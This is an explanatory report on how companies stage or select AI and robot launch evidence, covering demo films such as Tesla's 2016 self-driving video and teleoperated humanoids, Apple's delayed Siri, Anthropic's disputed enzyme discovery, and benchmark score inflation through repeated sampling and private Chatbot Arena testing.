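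Even so, the result should not have surprised anyone who had read the launch score. The agent failed most of its tasks in both tests, scoring 13.86% at launch and 15% with the team. The tasks were different, so the similarity of the scores is a coincidence. The team had more success with Cursor, a code editor in which a programmer directs the AI in small steps and can correct it early.

These figures are from Devin's first year and don't show what it can do now. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, and leading agents have also made steep gains on the Remote Labor Index, a controlled test that uses real freelance projects of the kind the Upwork film was about.

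### Apple's personalised Siri

Apple showed a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, at its developer conference in June 2024. The new Siri was supposed to use the user's messages and appointments, take account of what was on the screen, and carry out actions inside apps. Apple advertised these features when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, but the phone came without them. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements, according to Gioino (2026), in *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn't deliver*.

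Critics of Google and Cognition had argued about what a working system had really done, but iPhone 16 buyers had no personalised Siri to test.

Some iPhone owners sued Apple in a federal court in California. They alleged that the company had promoted AI features that did not yet exist and misled people into buying the phones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment* (2026). In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and a spokesperson said it had settled to concentrate on its products and services.

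The settlement covers every iPhone 16 model and some iPhone 15 models bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) puts the total at about 37 million devices. Owners can claim $25 per device, or as much as $95 if few owners file claims. Paying $25 for every device would cost $925 million, so the fund is large enough only if most owners don't claim. The buyers' lawyers told the court that they knew of no earlier case about a high-profile, allegedly false advertising campaign for AI.

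The two sides settled, so no court decided whether the advertisements were misleading, and the case did not publicly establish how much of the 2024 demonstration a working prototype could have done. The size of the payment is poor evidence on either point, since a company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. A separate group of plaintiffs, led by South Korea's National Pension Service, claims that the delays cost Apple's investors billions. Apple has asked the court to dismiss that case.

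On 8 June 2026, a month after the settlement, Apple announced an assistant called Siri AI as part of iOS 27, its new phone software. *iOS 27 Intros Siri AI* (Brome, 2026) described how the assistant uses the contents of the screen, messages and calendar events to understand a request. Apple released iOS 27 to the public on 14 September (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). The release included the three abilities that had been missing (personal context, awareness of the screen and actions in apps), but Apple still labelled Siri AI a beta, or test version, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta* (2026).

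Early reviews were mostly favourable, though some were more enthusiastic than others. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, was delighted after a month with a beta version. Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, found the new Siri practical but plain. Reviews like these can show that the features exist and that an experienced user finds them worthwhile, but not how often Siri AI picks the right message or books the right appointment.

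Apple released the new Siri to the public about 27 months after first demonstrating it. A customer who bought an iPhone 16 at launch to get the new Siri would have waited about two years. The 2026 version runs on new AI models, so its release does not show that the system Apple presented in 2024 was nearly ready.

### Anthropic's enzyme search

The last case concerns a published result and an argument about how much people contributed to it. On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic introduced a biology research group and its first finding. The company reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

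The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and are used in many standard laboratory techniques. In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how copies of Claude surveyed the regions around these enzymes' genes in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The agents found about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

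One candidate came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme was next to a partner gene and a row of repeated stretches of DNA, each about 200 letters long. The researchers named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

Anthropic disclosed more about the number of attempts behind its result than most companies do at a launch. The news site Bot Mutiny, in *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), compared the company's documents and found a count of 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours. It also found that the documents describe the human part of the work differently. According to the announcement, the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report describes two phases. In the first, the agents searched without human intervention and delivered written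 reports to human reviewers. In the second, the researchers directed the analysis, while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

These accounts are compatible if "the discovery" means the moment when an agent noticed the repeats. That happened in the first phase, and Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual. They also link this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. If the discovery includes working out what had been found and why it mattered, people directed part of it. The report states that people also chose the enzyme family before the search began.

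The challenge came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. He and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes, which they nicknamed "jumbotrons", for four years without publishing their results, and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had also shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre told The New York Times he was worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. The article also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

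According to CNN's report, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's. He did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search further than Anthropic suggested. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many researchers already knew about such systems.

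Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations. The company had acknowledged from the start that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing who read the technical report before the announcement, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further study.

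The dispute is over whether the finding was new and whether Claude found the system by itself. Mestre's account counts against novelty in the ordinary sense, because other people had already seen the repeats, although science usually credits whoever publishes first. The Copenhagen work can count for or against Claude's independence. If Claude had no knowledge of it, the agents found in under a day something that specialists had thought worth years of study, and the overlap makes the finding more credible. If unpublished results had reached the model, or the staff knew roughly what they hoped to find, the search was much less of an achievement.

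Nobody has produced evidence that either of those things happened. The initial prompt and the full transcripts of the first phase would be the best test of human guidance, because they would show what the agents had been told before one of them flagged the repeats. They would be less useful for ruling out that the model had absorbed something in training, and outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's word about that.

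The finding is also preliminary. Bot Mutiny quotes the technical report's statement that the researchers "have not shown that the RT is active" (RT is the reverse transcriptase), and what the system does for the virus is unknown. The comparison with CRISPR is based on how the DNA is arranged. Finding a real pattern is a success for this kind of search, but a smaller one than finding a new gene-editing tool, which readers of the headline might have expected.

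### Why known cases give no rate of staging

Each of these cases became known because somebody was able to check it, so they don't show that companies usually stage their launches. Google published the prompts. Cognition used a job posting and a software project that Brown could look up. Apple had promised features on a product that millions of people owned, and a team in Copenhagen happened to have studied the same enzymes. When a company films an agent on a private task and publishes nothing about how it made the film, outsiders have little to compare the film with.

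The number of exposed cases depends on how often companies stage launches and how often outsiders find out. Suppose there have been 1,000 launches and outsiders have exposed 20 as staged. If outsiders catch half of all staged launches, companies staged 40, or 4% of the total. If they catch one in twenty, companies staged 400, or 40%. Collecting more exposed cases would not help to choose between these estimates, because the share of staged launches that nobody exposed would still be unknown.

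Openness also distorts the record, because companies that disclose more are easier to criticise. The clearest evidence against the Gemini film came from Google's own blog post, and Anthropic's critics could cite its technical report. Another distortion is that satisfied customers seldom publish a table of every task they tried.

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose a list of launches before knowing how they turned out, such as every film that the ten largest developers released in a given year. They would then ask the same questions about each one, including how many takes the company recorded and what people did off camera, but for most launches only the company has the answers.

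## Case reports: launches of robots and self-driving cars

When a film shows a robot moving an object, the robot usually did move it, but viewers can't tell from the picture who or what was controlling the robot, how fast it really moved, or how much its makers had arranged beforehand. Such a film still seems harder to fake than a film of a chat program, because the audience can see a real machine moving a real object.

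### Why robot footage is easy to misread

On film, a robot controlled by a remote operator can look just like an autonomous one, whose own software decides what to do. The operator typically wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms with hand controllers. Engineers can also program a sequence of movements in advance and have the robot replay it, which works as long as nothing in the room has moved. Both kinds of film are still good evidence about the hardware, because even a skilled operator can't pick up a grape with a robot hand that is too clumsy to hold one.

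Sped-up footage can also make a robot's hesitations hard to notice. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence on 14 robot tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found that robots typically work three to ten times more slowly than people, and that footage of robots tidying bedrooms often runs at up to ten times its true speed. At ten times true speed, a 30-second hesitation lasts three seconds on screen. An owner who is out at work may not mind a slow robot, but would want to know about the hesitations.

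The makers can also prepare the objects. In one film that Rivière and Denain examined, a robot from Berkeley helps to assemble an IKEA shelf. It works with only one type of plank, a person drives all the screws, and the last plank has specially made handles. In another, a robot from Physical Intelligence unlocks a door with a key. It turns the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on that lock. Both films show these details, but a casual viewer could easily miss what they mean.

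Even an honest, unedited film can mislead people about what else the robot can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has long warned against confusing performance with competence. Someone who folds a shirt neatly can almost certainly fold a towel, pick the shirt up off the floor and notice that it is still wet. People often make this inference about each other, usually correctly, because human skills tend to come together. A robot trained to fold shirts may have none of the related skills. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations show robots trained for specific tasks in specific places, and they advise against assuming that a skill will transfer to new objects or rooms unless the maker has shown that it does.

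### Tesla's 2016 self-driving film

In October 2016 Tesla released a film of nearly four minutes in which one of its cars drives along side streets and a highway and then parks. Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*, notes that the man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel. A caption says he is "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the film on Twitter, writing "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

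The public learned how Tesla made the film mainly because of a lawsuit. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California, and his family sued. In July 2022, their lawyer questioned Ashok Elluswamy under oath. Elluswamy was the director of software for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, he was the first Tesla employee to confirm and describe how the company made the film.

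Elluswamy testified that Musk had asked for a demonstration of the system's capabilities. The car used a three-dimensional map that the team had made of a fixed route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took over during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking with nobody in it, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot. The lawyer asked whether the film showed what a production car could do at the time, and Elluswamy answered, "It does not." He said the purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

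By that account, the film showed a prototype on a prepared route. Tesla could have said so, but the caption and Musk's tweet described a car that already drove itself. The caption is also hard to reconcile with the test runs, in which the person in the driver's seat had to take control. The reported testimony doesn't include the number of test runs, so readers can't calculate a success rate even for this route.

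Outsiders rarely get evidence as strong as sworn testimony about a launch film. Reuters published this testimony in January 2023, more than six years after the film came out. The New York Times had reported the mapped route and the crash in 2021, relying on anonymous sources. The testimony establishes how Tesla made the film, but not whether the film led any driver to trust Autopilot too much. Federal investigators concluded that Huang's crash was probably due to his distraction and Autopilot's limits, and that Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers' attention had contributed.

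California's motor vehicle regulator was examining Tesla's self-driving advertising when the testimony came out, and the inquiry later led to a ruling on the company's product names. Elluswamy was right that such a system was possible, at least for the industry as a whole. Self-driving cars are now in wide use, and their crash records are much better evidence of safety than any film.

### Tesla's Optimus robots

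Tesla held an evening event at a film studio near Los Angeles in October 2024, mainly to present a driverless taxi. Its humanoid robots, called Optimus, walked among the guests, served drinks, played games and chatted. The walking was reportedly autonomous, but human operators did much of the rest, including the talking. Tesla didn't announce this from the stage. Some guests guessed it from the robots' fluent and varied voices, and at least one operator, speaking through a robot, told a guest that a human was helping.

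The robots' most impressive apparent ability was perhaps keeping up a conversation with strangers in a noisy crowd, but this was not evidence of what their software could do. The event did show that the robots could stand, walk and hold a cup near people for a few hours.

Two years later, in October 2026, Musk expected the first deliveries to customers outside Tesla around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He said that the hands, the AI and the robot's durability all needed more work, and that Tesla had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month of use. A one-evening party can't show whether a robot will last that long.

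Musk also complained that many impressive demonstrations of humanoid robots are scripted routines that would fail in the real world. He promised that within a month or two there would be a film of Optimus doing tasks that were not pre-programmed. This would answer his complaint, but the film could still show a teleoperated robot, since those aren't pre-programmed either. To rule out a repeat of the 2024 event, Tesla would also have to state that nobody was controlling the robot remotely.

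### NEO and its remote operators

The robotics company 1X has been more open about its operators. On 28 October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home, at $20,000 for delivery in 2026, or $499 a month for customers willing to wait longer. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, that from the first day NEO would open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. If it did not know how to do a chore, the owner could book a "1X Expert" to guide it.

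The expert does more than "guide" the robot. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, explained that a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset would take over the robot's body and cameras inside the customer's house. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before the launch, it did none of its tasks autonomously. In the newspaper's film, an operator explains that they are in another room of the building.

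1X's launch film labelled some scenes as autonomous. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee found two, in which NEO answers the door and puts away dishes, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a survey of robot videos. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, replied that everything the on-screen text presented as AI was "100% autonomous". 1X disclosed more than Tesla did in 2016 or at its 2024 event, but viewers still had to notice the labels and infer that a person might be controlling the robot in the other scenes.

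Børnich added that he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. In a later press release, AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, a 1X researcher said the company's new model could turn any prompt into "a fully autonomous robot action", even with objects NEO had never seen. Because a fully autonomous action can still fail, this claim doesn't show that the robot is reliable.

In July 2026, 1X published films of NEO's new hands screwing in light bulbs, building with Lego and picking grapes. In *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, a Chinese report that cites an interview in Wired, 钟 (2026) says that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. This matters less than it would in a film about chores, because 1X's page, *NEO's Hands*, is largely about strength and precision, including a claim that the hands can position themselves to within 0.2 millimetres.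 A remote-controlled hand that picks a grape without crushing it is fair evidence of fine control, but it doesn't show that NEO could be left alone to pick fruit.

It is too early to judge NEO from ordinary use. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that 1X has a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026. In July those deliveries had not yet begun, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. On 25 October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a headset. If operators control NEO for most chores, Børnich's hope of a mostly autonomous robot had not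 been fulfilled a year after the launch.

Operators help train robots, because recordings of a person doing a chore by controlling a robot can teach the AI model which movements work. Developers badly need such data. Tesla's cars collect data for its driving software, but it has no fleet of robots doing the same, and according to Lambert it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks. Operators can also rescue a robot that gets stuck. Loki Robotics, which reports running cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for more than six months, has said publicly that many unusual situations required teleoperation.

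The amount of teleoperation affects customers' privacy and the price they pay. If an operator costs $20 an hour, a subscriber's $499 a month would pay for about 25 hours of the operator's time, with nothing left for the robot. A company can absorb such a loss for a year while it collects data, but it can keep the price only if operator hours per customer fall. 1X could publish that number, which would be more useful to a buyer than another film.

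### Unitree's H2-X

The Chinese company Unitree released a film of its new humanoid, the H2-X, on 21 October 2026. The robot leaps over a car, dents a car door with kicks and jumps from a platform about four metres high. In staged emergencies, it also shields a person from an attacker and lifts the front of a car, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026). Unitree intends the robot for security and rescue work, but the film includes a warning for users to stay at least two to three metres away from it, according to 凤凰网's *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), a Chinese news report, and keeping that distance would be difficult for a person being rescued.

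The next day an H2-X tried a side flip in front of an audience at a conference in Hangzhou. It landed badly and fell, and the lower part of one leg came off. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reported that the company had not commented by 25 October. Unitree's shares rose 20% the day after the fall, so it seems not to have worried investors.

The filmed flip and the live fall are compatible. If the robot lands this flip 90% of the time, a film crew would rarely need a second take, but a live show with ten flips would include at least one fall about 65% of the time. One fall, like one success, is not enough to estimate the robot's success rate, and people share footage of a robot losing its leg much more eagerly than footage of a routine that went well.

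Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the robot in Unitree's rescue scenes was autonomous, teleoperated or pre-programmed. A pre-programmed robot could lift a car that the crew had parked in the right place, but on a real street it could not decide whether a person running towards it was an attacker. The newspaper also noted that the advertised endurance of about eight hours is for standing.

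Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said at the same conference that a robot may fail to carry out a model's correct instruction accurately, because its sensor readings and movements can both be off when it touches something. Most buyers don't yet depend on robots for work that requires this accuracy. Companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm IDC quoted by 凤凰网. Of these, 69% went to research and education, performances and displays, or government data collection, down from 83.8% in 2025. For a buyer who wants a robot to perform on stage, a film of acrobatics demonstrates the actual job, and the fall in Hangzhou was a failure at that job.

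### How often makers label their videos

Token Runner checked ten videos by six robot makers on 28 October 2026, looking for a statement, in the video or on the maker's page, that the robot was acting by itself:

| What the maker states | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is autonomous | 3 | Figure (3) |
| Partly labelled | 1 | AGIBOT |
| Not stated | 5 | Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree, UBTECH |
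| Not checked | 1 | 1X |

None of the videos indicates when a person is steering. Half don't indicate whether anyone is steering at all, including the H2-X launch video, which had 14.7 million impressions on the social network X. Unitree labels some of its posts, including one it marked "Fully Autonomous" in September. The missing label on the H2-X video might therefore mean that the robot was not autonomous, or only that nobody thought to add one.

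Ten videos are a very small sample, and they aren't independent. All three videos with clear labels come from Figure, and three of the five without them come from Boston Dynamics, so the count mostly reflects the habits of two companies. It can't support a claim such as "30% of robot videos are autonomous". The 1X video went unchecked because it had no captions, although 1X's launch film had on-screen labels.

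A label is also only the maker's word, as Token Runner itself points out. It is still useful because it turns an impression into a statement that a former employee, a customer or a court can later show to be false. Tesla's 2016 caption was such a label, and Elluswamy's testimony six years later made it possible to check.

### Longer runs and outside checks

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review is a stronger audit than a count of labels because it examines how reliably and quickly robots do each task, at what cost, and whether they can do it with new objects in new places. Robots had reached commercial production in two of the 14 tasks, picking warehouse items and underwater inspection, and pilot use in two more. None of the six household tasks had got beyond the laboratory. For watering plants, Rivière and Denain mention NEO's demonstration but note that it does not appear to be autonomous.

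The robots that succeeded mostly do unglamorous work. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimated that warehouse robots that pick items or unload boxes work more than 99% of the time. The buildings suit the robots and the job hardly varies, neither of which is true in a home.

Some makers have begun to publish runs long enough to include failures. Figure, a Californian company, released an uncut hour of a humanoid sorting packages on a conveyor belt. Rivière and Denain put its reliability at over 95% and its speed at about a quarter of an average worker's. Because the video is uncut, viewers can count the mistakes, although Figure chose which hour to publish. Viewers can't tell from the footage whether someone was operating the robot remotely, so they have to rely on Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, which describes the run as fully autonomous.

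In a demonstration, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention. It had a success rate of 99.4%, which implies about five bad napkins. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, so the deployed system did about as well as the demonstration. The clients also provide some outside check, since they would notice if many towels were badly folded. The achievement is narrow, because napkins and towels are far more uniform than a family's laundry.

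Homes are the harder test, and in September 2026 Figure published results from 30 homes that its robots had never been in. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of the trials, in which they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Without pretraining on a large dataset on human behaviour, the same system completed 9%. In February, Rivière and Denain had seen no sign that Figure's tidying robot could work in a new place, so this is a considerable advance if the results hold up.

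Figure's rules for the trials were stricter than those behind most demonstration films. The robot had to complete the whole task, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. For each task, Figure used one fixed version of the model in all 30 homes, so it could not pick the version that happened to do best in each home. Under these rules, the robots failed in more than four trials out of ten, and Figure wrote that it was not claiming to have solved general humanoid robotics.

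Figure ran these trials and counted the results itself, so Token Runner treats the 56% as the company's claim. Rivière and Denain were independent of the companies they assessed, but they too relied largely on videos and figures the companies had released. To confirm the result, someone outside Figure would have to choose the homes, watch the robots, check that nobody was controlling them, and count every attempt.

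## Launch scores chosen from many attempts

Developers can run a benchmark as often as they like before a launch and choose which run to publish. They have this choice even though a benchmark score covers many tasks and counts the failures, which makes it look harder to stage than a film.

Suppose the company with the booking agent tests it on 100 trips. It can have the agent plan each trip ten times and submit one of the ten plans. It can repeat the test at several effort levels, which set how long the model works on a task, or inside several scaffolds, and report the best result. It can also train a dozen versions of the model and launch the one with the highest score. Customers can also choose among answers or settings if the company sells the same options and they are willing to pay for them, but they get only the version that the company launched. If luck raised that version's score,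 customers can expect it to do worse on similar trips.

### Many answers to each question

When Google introduced Gemini in December 2023, its headline score was Gemini Ultra's 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Google compared this with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, but the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 answered each question once, after a prompt with five worked examples (a "5-shot" score). Gemini Ultra reasoned through each question 32 times. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, Google used the answer the model gave without the extra reasoning.

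Google's technical report on Gemini included both models' scores under both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 samples and a vote | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra beats GPT-4 under only one of the two methods, and the headline comparison used Gemini's higher score and GPT-4's lower one. The 90.0% was still a real result, because Google's procedure chose answers by vote, without using the correct answers. Anyone willing to pay for 32 samples per question could have done the same. Someone who asked a chatbot each question once would have got a score closer to the one in the first row.

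OpenAI used far more samples a year later. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 and meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. A non-profit, ARC Prize, now runs the test. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize presented the scores of a preview of o3, a new reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for two sample sizes, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) those for the o3 that OpenAI released the following April:

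| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on the same set of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Preview | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released | Low effort | 41% |
| Released | Medium effort | 53% |

ARC Prize estimates that the preview cost about $27 per task with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024. The larger run solved about 12 more tasks and cost about $453,000 more, or roughly $38,000 for each extra task solved. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

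The preview and the released o3 differed in more than sampling. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less computing power for each question. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Readers can't tell from the scores how much each difference contributed.

ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort, but the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this figure off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished first tended to be the easier ones. If the 63 missing answers count as failures, the score is about 30%.

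The preview was nevertheless a fair sign of what was coming. OpenAI reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, in *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model it sells to the public.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models that was very influential in 2025. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate players from their match results. An AI model that scores d points more than another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, so a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the time.

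Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased versions on the site under code names and could choose to publish only the score of the one they preferred. To count these versions, the researchers collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 64 private models to ten organisations. Meta had 43, with 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models and 16 on a leaderboard for tasks with images. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7.

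A model's statement about who made it is imperfect evidence. Some of LMArena's own experimental models replied that they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. The researchers had only one or two replies for a few of the 27 models they attributed to Meta, but 14 of the 27 named Meta or its Llama models more than 20 times each. LMArena did not dispute the count in its response to the study.

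Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They had no access to the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Meta had gained by choosing among them. They estimated the possible gain with a simulation and a small experiment.

### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Even if Meta's 27 versions were all equally good, their scores would differ, because each score depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. The typical size of this chance error, called the standard error, is about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

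A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of 27 scores is almost always too high because the developer picked it for being high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A single score has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors too high, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of 27 is. On average, the highest of the 27 is 2.0 standard errors too high.

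| Equally good versions tested | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | In Arena points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

These figures hold if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Singh and colleagues use a quicker approximation, √(2 ln N) standard errors for N versions. It gives 2.6 standard errors for 27 versions, which overstates the effect.

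A 13-point advantage corresponds to winning only 52% of contests, but it can move a model several places where scores are close. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly objected that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer who submits several copies of a model and keeps the highest-scoring one benefits from this noise.

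### How much of the gain is real

The larger disagreement was about versions that differ in quality. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 such versions raised the best score by about 50 points. One summary in their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which contradicts the main text and the appendix. LMArena replied that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen how much the versions differed in quality. In LMArena's own analysis, selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above.

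Both estimates can be right, because they measure different things. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, one of the values that Singh and colleagues consider. The best of 27 versions would score about 42 points above the average one. About 38 of those points would reflect visitors' real preference for that version, and only 4 would be luck. LMArena is therefore right that a large gain has to come from a better model, and that a ranking should help developers find one. Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain as bias, which is too strong if the developer releases the version that won.

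The researchers' complaint about fairness would apply even without luck, because a developer that submits 27 models can outrank a developer that has slightly better models but submits only one. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test privately. LMArena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

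Private testing also gives developers data on what visitors ask. In the researchers' experiment, training a model with a large share of Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

LMArena also argued that votes cast after a model's release soon remove the effect of luck on its score. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. If the earlier 3,000 votes still counted towards the score, those fresh votes would reduce a 13-point error to about 8 points. Dropping the earlier votes would remove the error.

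### The Llama 4 version that ranked second

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it promoted the second-place Arena ranking of a model called Maverick. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta acknowledged that the ranked model was an "experimental chat version". The standard Maverick that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, a difference that luck can't explain.

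LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its scores for length and formatting, the model fell from second to fifth. Style therefore explains part of its success with voters, but even in fifth place it was far ahead of the released version. The ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many models have nearly the same score.

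Meta included the word "Experimental" in the name of the ranked model. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, noted that readers were not told that the result did not apply to the freely available version. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in a podcast interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version to rank near the top. He added that the released model had no such tuning, and that rankings of this kind often reflect uses ordinary customers don't have. That may well be a good reason to release a different model, but it is also a reason not to advertise the tuned model's rank.

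### Two launch tables from November 2026

Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a comparison of 15 scores. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted 13 where Fable or Mythos came first. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, Fable scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. Fable ran at an effort level called Xhigh and Carbon at Medium, so the comparison doesn't show how those two would rank at equal effort or equal cost.

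Fable scored lower at Max, the highest effort level, than at Xhigh, and cost an average of $44.70 per task. At High it cost $6.72. Quoting the 49.1% with the $6.72 would combine one setting's score with another's price. If all the settings were equally good, choosing the best of three would be expected to raise the score by less than one standard error, so the main risk is a misleading price.

A top score can take considerable time and money. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O’Shei (2026) cites measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines nine tests. Fable led the index with 65 points but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That may be cheap for checking software overnight, but few people would wait 45 minutes for an answer in a conversation.

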